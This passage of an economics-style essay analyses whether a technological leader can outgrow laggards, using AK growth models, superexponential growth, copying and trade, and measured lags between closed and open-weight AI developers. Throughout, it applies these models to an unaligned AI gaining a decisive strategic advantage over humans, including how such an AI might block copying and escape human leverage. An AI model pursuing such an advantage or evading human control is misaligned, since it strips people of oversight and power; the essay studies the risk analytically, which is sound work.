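The convergence formula, (1 − α)(n + g + δ), shows how an ordinary economy turns into an AK economy. As capital's share of income, α, approaches one, the rate falls toward zero. At the same time, the long-run cost of lower productivity rises. If productivity is 1% lower for capital and labour alike, output is 1% lower, so investment and eventually capital are lower, which reduces output by a further α%. That reduces capital again, and so on. The total loss is approximately

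1 + α + α² + … = 1/(1 − α) percent

This is 1.5% when α is one third and 20% when α is 0.95. When α is one, the sum has no limit, so the laggard never settles at a fixed fraction of the leader's output, and the level gap becomes a growth gap.

The table shows the result for a laggard with five-sixths of the leader's productivity and the same saving rate. The third column sets n + g + δ to 6%, as in the earlier example.

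| Capital's share of income, α | Long-run output relative to the leader | Time to close half the gap to the long-run path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One third | 76% | 17 years |
| Two thirds | 58% | 35 years |
| 95% | 2.6% | 231 years |
| 100% | Falls toward zero | Never |

Much of the convergence between countries may have come from diminishing returns to capital. A fully automated economy would not have those diminishing returns, so copying would be the only brake left from the growth models. In an ordinary economy, copying can stop the laggard's share from shrinking by holding its productivity at a steady fraction of the leader's, but in an AK economy the share keeps shrinking unless copying closes the gap completely.

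### Land

Diminishing returns might come back if machines need something that nobody can make more of. Trammell and Korinek model this as land, which stands for all natural resources. They assume landowners receive 5% of income, roughly the share that natural resources earn today. Automation then raises capital's share from 33% to 95% instead of 100%. The economy is no longer strictly an AK economy, but for a given rate of technological progress it still grows more than ten times as fast as before.

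A 5% share for land helps the laggard little. As in the third row of the table, a laggard with the same amount of land and five-sixths of the productivity would keep falling behind until its output settled at 2.6% of the leader's. Convergence would be faster than in the table because growth would be faster. With growth of 18% and depreciation of 5%, half of the gap to the long-run path would close in about 60 years.

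A hard limit on resources would help more. If machines can't work without some resource and nothing can replace it, growth eventually stops and nearly all income goes to the resource's owners. A laggard that still owned its share would then be safe. But Trammell and Korinek think such a limit is unlikely to matter in the foreseeable future. Sunlight delivers energy to the Earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as humans use it. By the time the limit matters, the leader may have bought or taken most of the resource.

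### Trade and investment

Trade can have the same effect as diminishing returns. *Long Run Policy Analysis and Long Run Growth* (1990) described a class of models in which differences in government policy make countries grow at different rates. Acemoglu and Ventura (2002), in *The World Income Distribution*, showed that trade removes these lasting differences in growth rates in a world of AK economies. In their model, each country makes its own kinds of goods. A country that accumulates capital faster has to sell more of its goods abroad, so their price falls and investing at home becomes less profitable, while slower countries get higher prices for their goods and investing there becomes more profitable. In the long run, all countries grow at the same rate, even if they trade only a little and never copy each other's technology.

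The evidence for the mechanism comes from ordinary economies. Acemoglu and Ventura estimate that when a country grows one percentage point faster because it is accumulating capital, the price of its exports relative to its imports falls by about 0.6 points.

The amount of trade still affects how far behind the laggard ends up. Suppose the laggard gets one-sixth less new capital for the same spending, and a 1% fall in the price of an export raises the amount sold by 2%. Under the model's equations, the laggard then settles at about 54% of the leader's income if exports make up 30% of its income, and at about 16% if they make up 10%.

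The laggard also has to make something the leader wants and can't easily make itself. If the two countries' goods are perfect substitutes, faster accumulation doesn't lower the leader's export prices, and trade no longer acts as a brake. Coefficient Giving expects automated factories at the frontier to undercut manufacturing in poor countries, which would leave those countries mainly minerals, energy and tourism to sell. Two AI systems that run on similar chips and do similar work have even less reason to specialise, so trade is probably a weaker brake between them than between countries.

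A laggard might instead invest its capital with the leader. In a fully automated economy, factories need no local workers and can operate almost anywhere, so the owner of less productive machines could sell them and buy shares in better ones. Its wealth would then grow as fast as the leader's without any copying. Trammell points out that the fastest-growing investments may be open only to large private investors. An unaligned AI leader also poses a more basic problem, because shares have value only while their owner can make the company pay. Humans who invest in an AI's growth instead of their own may lose the power to do that.

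## Leads that reinforce themselves

In an AK economy, a leader with better machines outgrows a laggard, but the leader's growth rate stays the same unless its machines improve. If growth also sped up as an economy got bigger, being ahead would make the leader grow faster and get further ahead. In his post for Forethought, Davidson argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the work humans do, could cause this kind of growth. A country could use its output to build more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output to build still more. He calls the post speculative and notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

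### Growth that rises with size

Davidson's example is an economy whose output after t years is

Y0/(1 − kY0t)

where Y0 is its output at the start and k is a constant. The growth rate on this path is always k times current output, so an economy that doubles in size also doubles its growth rate. This curve is a hyperbola, and growth whose rate keeps rising is known as superexponential. The formula gives infinite output after 1/(kY0) years, so it can only describe the period before physical limits slow growth down.

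Suppose the leader starts with 60% of world output and grows at 3% a year. The laggard has the other 40%, so by the same formula it grows at 2%.

| Years | Leader's growth rate | Laggard's growth rate | Leader's share of output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3% | 2% | 60% |
| 10 | 4.3% | 2.5% | 63% |
| 20 | 7.5% | 3.3% | 69% |
| 30 | 30% | 5% | 86% |
| 33 | 300% | 5.9% | 98% |

If the growth rates had stayed at 3% and 2%, the leader would have had only 68% after 33 years.

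The laggard reaches the leader's starting output after about 17 years and then follows the leader's path with that same delay. The delay is fixed, as in the previous section, but here growth never settles at a constant rate, so the ratio of their outputs never settles either.

The example leaves out trade. If countries trade freely, their growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc must produce more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. The United States and its allies already produce that much. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he thinks a similar shift could take the United States alone to about 70%.

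Breaking off trade would be expensive, since no country can make advanced computer chips by itself. Davidson supposes that everyone's output initially falls to a third of its previous level, which would leave the leader's share unchanged. If output doubled every year or faster, the leader would soon make up the loss. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw in order to negotiate terms that protect its lead.

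In the strategy-stealing example, humans start with 99% of resources and an unaligned AI with 1%. If larger economies grow faster, the humans' economy should grow far faster than the AI's, provided that the humans trade with one another, have AI about as good as the unaligned one, and keep the unaligned AI from sharing in their growth. The unaligned AI would need either a large technological lead to overcome this advantage or access to the larger economy through trade.

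### How fast copying has to be

Davidson thinks copying is the most convincing objection to his argument. Suppose each party's own-growth rate is proportional to its productivity, and copying adds c times the leader's proportional lead to the laggard's growth rate, as in the exponential form of the catch-up formula. The lead then shrinks while c is higher than the laggard's own-growth rate and widens once c is lower.

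In the two economies above, with output standing for productivity and c at 5%, the leader starts 50% ahead, and copying cuts its lead to about 32% over 18 years. By then the laggard's own-growth rate has passed 5%, and the lead starts to widen, reaching about 63% by year 30. In the logistic form, where copying has a top speed, c has to be higher than the leader's growth rate, and the lead starts to widen after only 13 years.

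No constant catch-up rate is enough if growth keeps accelerating, so the laggard needs copying to speed up too. It may not, because much copying runs at human speed. Someone has to notice a new product, take it apart, work out how its maker built it and set up a factory. If that takes a year and the leader's AI is making progress a hundred times as fast as today, the leader will have made a century of progress at today's rate by the time the copy is ready. Spying may also get harder when AI systems do the research, because few people will know the secrets and foreign agents can't get hired onto teams with no human members.

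But the laggard may have AI of its own. If AI can design a new machine a hundred times as fast as people can, it should also be able to copy one much faster than people can, since a copier starts with a working example. Copying then keeps pace with design as long as the laggard's AI is nearly as good as the leader's. If the laggard is six months behind while AI is improving extremely fast, its AI may be much worse at reverse engineering, and the products it copies may be obsolete by the time it can make them.

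### Blocking the spread of technology

Methods can leak even if the leader wants to keep them secret. A public announcement can be enough of a clue. When OpenAI introduced its o1 model, it showed a graph of how the model's performance rose with the computing power used to answer each question. Davidson thinks this made similar systems much easier to build. Customers who pay to use a model can train their own models on its outputs. Spies and hackers can steal secrets, and anyone who buys a robot or a chip can take it apart.

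Davidson expects a lot of copying mainly because most of the world's factories and workers are outside whichever country leads in AI. An American AI company could earn a great deal by having its AI direct workers in a German factory to build robots. Those robots, and the next generation they built, would be in Germany. If several American companies competed for the work, the German factory might keep most of the profit. He leaves open whether the American companies could eventually buy up the factories, or instruct their AIs not to help anyone copy their designs.

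To stop all this, a government would have to forbid many of its own companies' most profitable sales. England passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but smugglers and spies got plans and know-how out. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to prevent copying. He doubts that the United States would do this as things stand. The policy would make the country poorer in the short run, its companies would compete to get around it, and many Americans would object to shutting out other democracies.

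He can imagine two exceptions. A small group might seize power, use obedient AIs to run the government and the economy, and block any trade that helped rivals. Or the United States and its allies might try to outgrow authoritarian countries for ideological or national security reasons. Their export controls on AI chips are already a step in that direction. A bloc led by China could do the same if China took the lead in AI.

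Members of such a bloc might worry about the precedent. If 51 people out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

A single company would find it easier than a country to avoid trades that spread its methods, because it has no competing domestic firms to restrain. But it would start much smaller. In Forethought's example, a company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of physical capital, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion in nine months. Davidson initially doubted that growth would be that fast, but later decided it was more plausible because the company's AI might improve a great deal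 before the nine months began.

An unaligned AI might be even better coordinated than a company, because it wouldn't have employees who could leave for a rival. But it would have to trade until it could supply its own energy and machines.

A temporary lead could also have permanent effects. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. Suppose a leader has 90% of world output when it becomes possible to collect the rest of that energy, and it takes 90% of what is available. The laggards may eventually catch up in productivity as technology reaches its limits, but the leader would still own 90% of the energy. Its share could be even larger if the first to collect the energy can take all of it.

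### Leads in ideas and leads in years

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that even if AI progressed gradually, one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of a lead to take over the world. His *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) restates the argument and corrects a mistake in it.

He starts from the claim that a 30-year technological lead was probably enough for world domination during and after the Industrial Revolution. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of four months to three years would be worth as much. Leads of that length are fairly common today, so a project that kept one for a few years while progress sped up might be able to take over.

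The mistake was to treat a lead in ideas as a lead in time. Suppose the leading project has 30 secret ideas and a rival finds 10 ideas a year. The leader is three years ahead. If the rival speeds up to 100 ideas a year, the same 30 ideas put the leader less than four months ahead. The leader would need 300 secret ideas to stay three years ahead.

Kokotajlo compares two projects that keep all their ideas secret to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The two economies on Davidson's hyperbolic path likewise stay 17 years apart. But if 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public discoveries, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The first car's lead in metres grows slightly, but its lead in seconds shrinks sharply. Keeping a three-year lead under these conditions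 would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

He concluded that "my original argument was wrong," but still thought a decisive lead was possible if progress was concentrated enough. He thought it would probably be enough for a single corporation to do 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. A known leader may also attract more talent and investment, get more data from its users, and lobby for rules that hold back its competitors. In the discussion below the review, he agreed that leaks and spying probably wouldn't speed up as much as AI research. He thought this made a decisive lead more likely than in the past, but was unsure whether it outweighed the effect of public discoveries.

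Whether the laggard can gain ground therefore depends on how much of the leader's progress comes from public knowledge. An unaligned AI's lead in years could shrink even if it kept every discovery secret, as long as most of the ideas it used came from public research. If nearly all of them came from its own secret research, the lead would last.

### First movers in earlier growth spurts

The economist Robin Hanson expects copying to prevent a runaway lead, because it has usually done so before. In *Outside View of Singularity* (2008), he compares the arrival of advanced AI with earlier jumps in the growth rate, including those that came with humans, farming and industry. Whoever started each jump gained an advantage, but that advantage seems to have shrunk each time.

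Hanson thinks better communication is part of the reason. When a group can't share what it knows, its new methods spread only if it displaces other groups, as early humans did. When it can, other groups can adopt the methods and survive. Economies have also become more dependent on each other. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but didn't gain much on the rest of Western Europe because the region was already closely connected, while Western Europe as a whole gained much more on everyone else.

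Hanson argues in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson* (2016) that the same will hold for AI. Other groups will either copy an innovation or offer something that complements it, and the innovator will need to trade with them. One AI could gain a decisive advantage only if it didn't need anyone else, which he considers unlikely. He also thinks intelligence consists of many separate abilities, so one insight won't improve them all. Google's software advances gave it a large advantage in its own industry, but not over the whole world economy.

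Hanson returned to the subject after the release of ChatGPT. He writes in *AI Risk Again* (2023) that one small venture could become more powerful than everyone else combined only if it stopped all the others from using its key innovation throughout the period of explosive growth. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), he points out that powerful technologies rarely stay secret within one project for long.

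This evidence comes from only a handful of cases, and the industrial one is less reassuring than it sounds. European powers had colonised much of Africa and Asia by 1900, and the income gap between the richest and poorest countries kept widening for most of the twentieth century. Many of the lagging countries eventually copied the leaders' technology, but some had lost control of their land long before. The easy movement of ideas within Western Europe did little for anyone outside it.

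AI may also be easier to hide than earlier technologies. A commenter on Hanson's 2008 post objected that anyone could see how farmers and factory owners worked, whereas a company can keep its AI's code on a server and show customers only the results. Hanson is also arguing mainly against a sudden takeover by one small project. A growth gap that copying only partly offsets would do its damage more slowly, but it wouldn't require one crucial secret.

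### A model of self-reinforcing leads

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, Sytsma (2026) models when an early lead in AGI fades and when it reinforces itself. The model has a leading bloc of countries and a lagging one. The leader can be ahead in the quality of its technology, in how widely it has deployed AI, and in hardware such as chips and data centres.

Let x be the natural logarithm of the ratio between the leader's and the laggard's technology, and let z be the same for deployment. If there is plenty of hardware and the leader's initial head start is over, the gaps change at the rates

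dx/dt = λ_x x + βz

dz/dt = ρx + λ_z z

The coefficient λ_x measures how a technology gap affects its own growth. It is negative if copying has the stronger effect, and the gap then tends to close. At −0.14, the gap halves in about five years. This works like Benhabib and Spiegel's intermediate, logarithmic case. The coefficient is positive if better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than others can copy it. At 0.1, the logarithm of the ratio doubles every seven years, and each doubling squares the ratio. A 20% lead becomes 44% after seven years and 107% after 14, and after 28 years the leader's technology is more than 18 times as good.

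A lead can also widen when λ_x is negative. The number β measures how much wider deployment improves the technology, for example because the developer learns from its users. The number ρ measures how much better technology leads to wider deployment. The deployment gap also tends to close by itself, so λ_z is negative. In that case, the gaps widen if

βρ > λ_x λ_z

Suppose λ_x and λ_z are both −0.2, so each gap would halve in about three and a half years if the other had no effect on it. If β and ρ are both 0.1, a lead in both technology and deployment still fades, but takes twice as long to halve. If they are both 0.3, the gaps feed each other enough to double about every seven years, even though copying is just as strong.

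Scarce hardware slows this down because the leader can't deploy more AI than its chips can run. But a richer leader can buy more chips, which lets it deploy more AI, learn more and become richer still. Suppose technology leads fade at 10% a year, hardware leads fade at 20%, and a gap in log income adds 5% of its size to the hardware gap each year. By Sytsma's condition for this case, the lead widens if β is above 0.3.

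### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with coefficients drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader began with outside advantages that lasted between three months and two years and then faded. Investment responded quickly to higher productivity in half of the runs and slowly in the other half.

In about 21% of the runs, the two blocs converged, or moved back toward equality. In about half of all runs, the leader became at least a hundred times as rich as the laggard within 20 years. If the two start level, that requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. A longer head start had little effect on whether the blocs converged but widened the gap when they didn't. With fast investment, a hundredfold gap emerged in 46% of runs with a three-month head start and 62% of runs with a two-year head start.

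Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96% had a positive λ_x. They took about ten years on average to get there. Nearly all the others depended on the leader spending its extra income on hardware.

Sytsma then tested two policies the laggard could adopt once the leader was five times as rich. One, which the report calls full-stack denial, combines tight controls on advanced chips with limits on the leader's ability to build more hardware. The other, ecosystem containment, uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table shows how often each policy prevented a hundredfold gap that would otherwise have occurred.

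| Policy | Technology lead feeds itself (λ_x positive) | Technology lead fades by itself (λ_x negative) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

Denial worked better when the laggard acted earlier. When the technology lead reinforced itself (λ_x > 0), strong denial prevented about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps if the laggard acted early. Where denial failed, even the strong version delayed the hundredfold gap by only 1.3 years on average.

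### How much the results depend on the inputs

The model shows clearly how a lead could reinforce itself, but the percentages are weak evidence of how likely that is. Sytsma drew λ_x uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62% of the runs began with a self-reinforcing technology lead. With the other ranges in the report, any positive λ_x makes the gaps widen, so most runs diverged because of the range chosen for λ_x.

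The totals can be roughly divided between the two kinds of run.

| Technology coefficient | Runs | Converge | Diverge, but less than hundredfold | Reach a hundredfold gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negative | About 1,500 | 56% | 38% | 5% |
| Positive | About 2,500 | 0% | 22% | 78% |
| All | 4,000 | 21% | 28% | 51% |

Someone who gave a self-reinforcing technology lead only a one-in-five chance, but accepted the other assumptions, would expect convergence in about 45% of cases and a hundredfold gap in about 20%.

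The upper limit of 0.50 has a weak basis. Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software now improves by about 1.4 log points a year, which is a doubling every six months, and assumes that AI researchers make this four times as fast. If half of the improvement counts toward the quality of technology and a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader, the leader improves about 0.53 log points a year faster. This is an enormous difference in growth rates, but it would add the same amount to the logarithm of the ratio between leader and follower each year. The coefficient λ_x instead multiplies the existing gap, so the two have the same effect only when the leader is about 2.7 times ahead.

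Values near the upper limit also produce absurd results. If λ_x is 0.5, a 1% lead in technology becomes a ratio of about 10^95 after 20 years. The model can show whether a small gap will grow or shrink, but no real gap could grow that large.

Sytsma drew β and ρ from between zero and one and acknowledges that they have no empirical precedent. These ranges also favour divergence. If hardware were plentiful, about two-thirds of the possible pairs of β and ρ would outweigh even the strongest copying in the simulations. But more than half of the runs with a negative λ_x still converged, largely because scarce hardware interrupts the loop between deployment and learning.

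The policy results also depend on the parameter values chosen. Strong denial lowers λ_x by 0.06, which can't make a value of 0.3 negative, so the chosen values partly explain why it fails against a self-reinforcing technology lead. Strong denial's success in the other case is based on only about 80 runs.

In Sytsma's model, the pull of copying and the leader's self-reinforcement both rise with the logarithm of the gap, so whichever is stronger at the start stays stronger. Sytsma adds in a footnote that if catch-up intensified as the gap grew, some of the unlimited divergence would become a very large but finite gap.

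For example, suppose self-reinforcement adds 0.1 times the logarithm of the ratio to the leader's relative growth, and copying follows the exponential form with c at 5%. A small lead widens at first, but copying strengthens faster than self-reinforcement, and the gap stops growing when the leader is about 3.5 times as productive. With c at 2%, it stops at about 14 times. If copying has a top speed, as in the logistic form, a lead that gets large enough will keep growing. The evidence from countries suggested a top speed but did not establish one. In a fully automated economy, even a productivity gap that settled at this size would make the laggard's share of wealth shrink quickly.

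Sytsma's model assumes that AGI reliably does what its operators intend, and it leaves out trade in goods between the blocs. To apply it here, we would have to treat aligned and unaligned AI as the two blocs, with unaligned AI ahead. In the model, the leader's outside advantages disappear within a few years, but an alignment tax could last as long as the constraints that cause it. If the tax slowed the aligned AI's technology by one percentage point a year and λ_x were −0.14, the technology gap would settle at about 7%, assuming deployment did not feed back into the gap. With a lasting tax, even the runs that now converge would end in a constant gap instead of equality.

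## How quickly AI developers copy one another

Sytsma's simulations relied on a guess about whether a technology lead fades or reinforces itself. The closest thing to direct evidence is how long trailing AI developers take to match the leaders. Researchers usually compare closed models, which people can use only through the developer's own service, with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Recently the best closed models have come from American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the best open-weight ones mostly from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu. These comparisons measure lags between developers, and nobody has measured the lag between aligned and unaligned AI.

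### From an index to a lag in months

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. We measure the lag of open-weight models by taking the best one on a given day and finding the last day on which the best model of any kind scored no higher.

For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it was released on 20 April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 had fallen just short of that level in August 2025, with 150, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed it on 18 November, with 153.5, so K2.6 was five months behind. Epoch repeats this calculation for every day in a period and averages the results, so the lag also grows on days when nobody releases anything.

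Epoch AI's test is more lenient than this example because the scores are uncertain. Epoch resamples the benchmark results many times and counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it beats the older model in at least 5% of the samples. By this test, the average lag was three months between January 2023 and October 2025. For January to May 2026, Epoch found a lag of four months, or six if the open-weight model must have the higher score.

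The gap was about 7 points in the first period and 8 in the second. OpenAI took more than eight months to improve by about that much, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points takes seven months. The four-month figure is therefore best read as a low estimate.

### Public and private tests

Developers can train their models on public benchmark questions, or on very similar tasks, which can make a lag look shorter than it is. DeepSeek's own figures showed its open-weight model V4 Pro performing as well as American models that were about two months old. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the model on nine benchmarks, two of them not public, and found it about eight months behind.

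CAISI estimates a capability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. It assumes that a model solves a task with probability

1/(1 + e^(δ − θ))

so a model has an even chance when the task's difficulty equals its capability. On the scale CAISI publishes, 200 points roughly triple the odds of success. V4 Pro scores 800 and GPT-5.5 scores 1,260, so on a task where V4 Pro has an even chance, GPT-5.5 succeeds about 93% of the time. The two are close on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, at 90% and 96%. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, they score 44% and 78%.

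The same difference appears across a wider range of tests. In 2026, open-weight models reached a given score roughly four to six months after the first closed model did on nine public benchmarks, and eight to ten months after on eight private ones. Some of the private gap may be artificial, because people who run private tests often use outside companies to host open-weight models, and a badly configured host makes a model look worse. Bad hosting is unlikely to explain CAISI's result, since CAISI ran V4 Pro itself and first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores.

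Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found a shorter lag. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June, matched a model from December overall and one from February on cybersecurity tasks. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro were four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, compared with six to ten months for most open-weight models the institute had tested in 2025. By October, Zhipu had released GLM-5.3, which was six to seven months behind according to Barry's Epoch analysis, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

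| Source | Date | What the lag covers | Lag in months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Overall index, average since 2023 | 3 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | 8 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Overall index, average since January | 4 (6 by the stricter test) |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber | 4 |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, cyber | 4 to 7 |
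| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 |

Popular rankings can hide a lag. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, beat the best American models in a public ranking of front-end coding. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported 41 tests of turning a known software flaw into an attack. K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the strongest models did so in 20 of the 41 tests on average.

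It's unclear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Epoch's overall figure rose slightly while the British cyber figure fell, and each new release can change either by a month or two. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls on chips. Still, on all of these measures, trailing models have stayed within a year of the frontier even as it advanced considerably.

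### How DeepSeek followed o1

A steady lag doesn't prove that copying is strong, since even Kokotajlo's two secretive projects stayed a constant time apart. The period after the leader suddenly jumps ahead is more informative. OpenAI made such a jump on 12 September 2024 when it released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem at length before answering.

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, a little over four months after OpenAI released o1-preview. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, compared the two companies' models on benchmarks from that period, scaled so that the best result counts as 100. R1 started about 12 points behind. DeepSeek closed this gap with an update in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview. DeepSeek still trailed the frontier, because OpenAI and Google had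 released stronger models by then, but it had kept reasoning models from becoming a lasting advantage for OpenAI.

DeepSeek could build R1 quickly because it added reasoning to a strong conventional model, V3, which it had finished in December 2024. By Epoch's estimates, V3 took 3.4 × 10^24 computing operations to train and R1 took 4 × 10^24 in all, so about 85% of the computation was already done. DeepSeek's researchers had also developed their own methods for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error. A company without V3 or those researchers could have read the same announcement from OpenAI and got much less out of it, which is Cohen and Levinthal's point about absorptive capacity.

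Researchers then copied R1 by training smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen series on its outputs. A version with 32 billion parameters scored 73% on a set of competition maths problems, compared with R1's 80%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 29%.

Cloutier and colleagues argue that catch-up is getting faster. They divide recent history into three eras and find that open-weight models took about half as long in each era as in the one before to match the era's first closed model. In the latest era, that of AI agents, Kimi K2.6 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. But the trend rests on only three points and depends on where each era starts. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was stronger than Opus 4.5 on the same benchmarks, and an open-weight model took six months to pass it. Cloutier and colleagues also write that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. That must be an exaggeration, but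 a model can match an older one on tests well before it can replace the older model at work.

### The channels

A way of copying other developers narrows the gap only if it helps the laggard more than the leader. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) applies this test to developers with about a tenth of the leaders' computing power, and finds that the leaders can also copy from them in several of these ways.

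Ideas spread between AI developers through published papers, gossip and researchers who change jobs. Sometimes knowing that something can be done is enough. Runners broke the four-minute mile more often after one of them had done it, and several developers built reasoning models within months of o1's release. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But the leading developers read papers too, and they can outbid others for staff. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

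A developer that copies a new method also has to train a model with it. Even a laggard that understood the method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a training run, while the leader kept improving. In practice, it would also need to run experiments. MiniMax and Zhipu use more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs, so copying has not saved them most of the cost of research. The same was largely true of the manufacturers Mansfield studied.

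When a developer releases a model's weights, rivals can download the model instead of training their own. But leading developers rarely release the weights of their best models. In August 2025, OpenAI released an open-weight model that scored 141 on Epoch's index, and two days later it released GPT-5, a closed model that scored 150. Meta was for years the main American advocate of open weights, but has since moved towards closed models.

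Epoch considers distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, the most promising way for a lagging developer to catch up. It needs little data. About 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) are enough to distil R1 into a smaller model, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling Claude. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, states that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models.

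It is less clear how much distillation helps developers who are behind catch up. Epoch's tentative guess is that it cuts the computing power needed for a given level of ability several-fold, which would narrow a tenfold disadvantage in computing power but not remove it. Distilled models can do well on particular benchmarks and worse elsewhere, and learning to reason across many kinds of task still takes large-scale practice by trial and error. A distilled model may also pick up things other than skills from its teacher, which a later section covers.

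Developers can try to block distillation by closing suspicious accounts, but proxy networks are designed to make one customer look like many. Developers can also keep their strongest models to themselves. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected users access to Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish. It did this for security, but restricting access also makes a model harder to distil. Even so, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic analysis, found that Zhipu's openly available model had strong abilities of the same kind five months later. Zhipu didn't necessarily get them from Mythos Preview, and Anthropic had released another powerful model, Fable 5, to the public in June.

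### Computing power has to be bought

Any number of developers can use a known algorithm at once, while a chip can do only one developer's work at a time. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

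A simple calculation shows why this keeps laggards behind even if every algorithm leaks at once. Let effective computing power be the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and suppose that it alone determines how capable a model is. If the leader's effective computing power grows by a factor of G each year and is R times the laggard's, the lag in years is

ln R/ln G

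If R is 10 and G is 20, an invented but not extreme figure, the lag is about nine months. If distillation has the same effect as cutting R to 3, the lag falls to a little over four months. If the laggard has only a hundredth of the leader's computing power and no distillation, the lag is 18 months. A developer in this position can shorten the lag further only by buying more chips, finding algorithms the leader doesn't have, or getting more out of the leader's models, because better copying of algorithms no longer helps.

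Matching an older model is much cheaper than building a new one. In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch's index, close to the 150 that GPT-5 scored less than six months earlier, with about a tenth of the estimated training computation. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and some of the saving may come from distillation. Running models has also become cheaper. UK AISI compared Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, released five months later, on cybersecurity tasks that both solved every time. Opus cost $12.50 per task, and DeepSeek cost $0.28 at advertised prices. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less.

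Copying helps a party that only needs to reach a fixed level of ability, but it helps less in a competition for shares, where the leader's newer models also run on more chips.

### What the months leave out

These lags measure the time between releases, but a leader can use a model before releasing it. OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it. Cloutier and colleagues suggest a delay of about 114 days between the end of training for Mythos and the release of Fable 5. If a leader releases its models four months after training them and a laggard waits only one month, a four-month lag between releases means the laggard finished training seven months after the leader. The difference matters more as developers use their newest models to speed up their own research, because a leader then benefits from a model that nobody else can study or distil.

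The lead among open-weight developers has also changed hands. Meta's Llama 3.1 was the strongest open-weight model in mid-2024, DeepSeek took over that winter, and Moonshot and Zhipu have led at various times since, while Meta's Llama 4 was a disappointment. The measured lag is that of whichever follower is doing best at the time, and a follower picked in advance would usually be further behind. This is De Long's objection again, and it matters here because humans can't count on the most successful copier being the one with an aligned AI.

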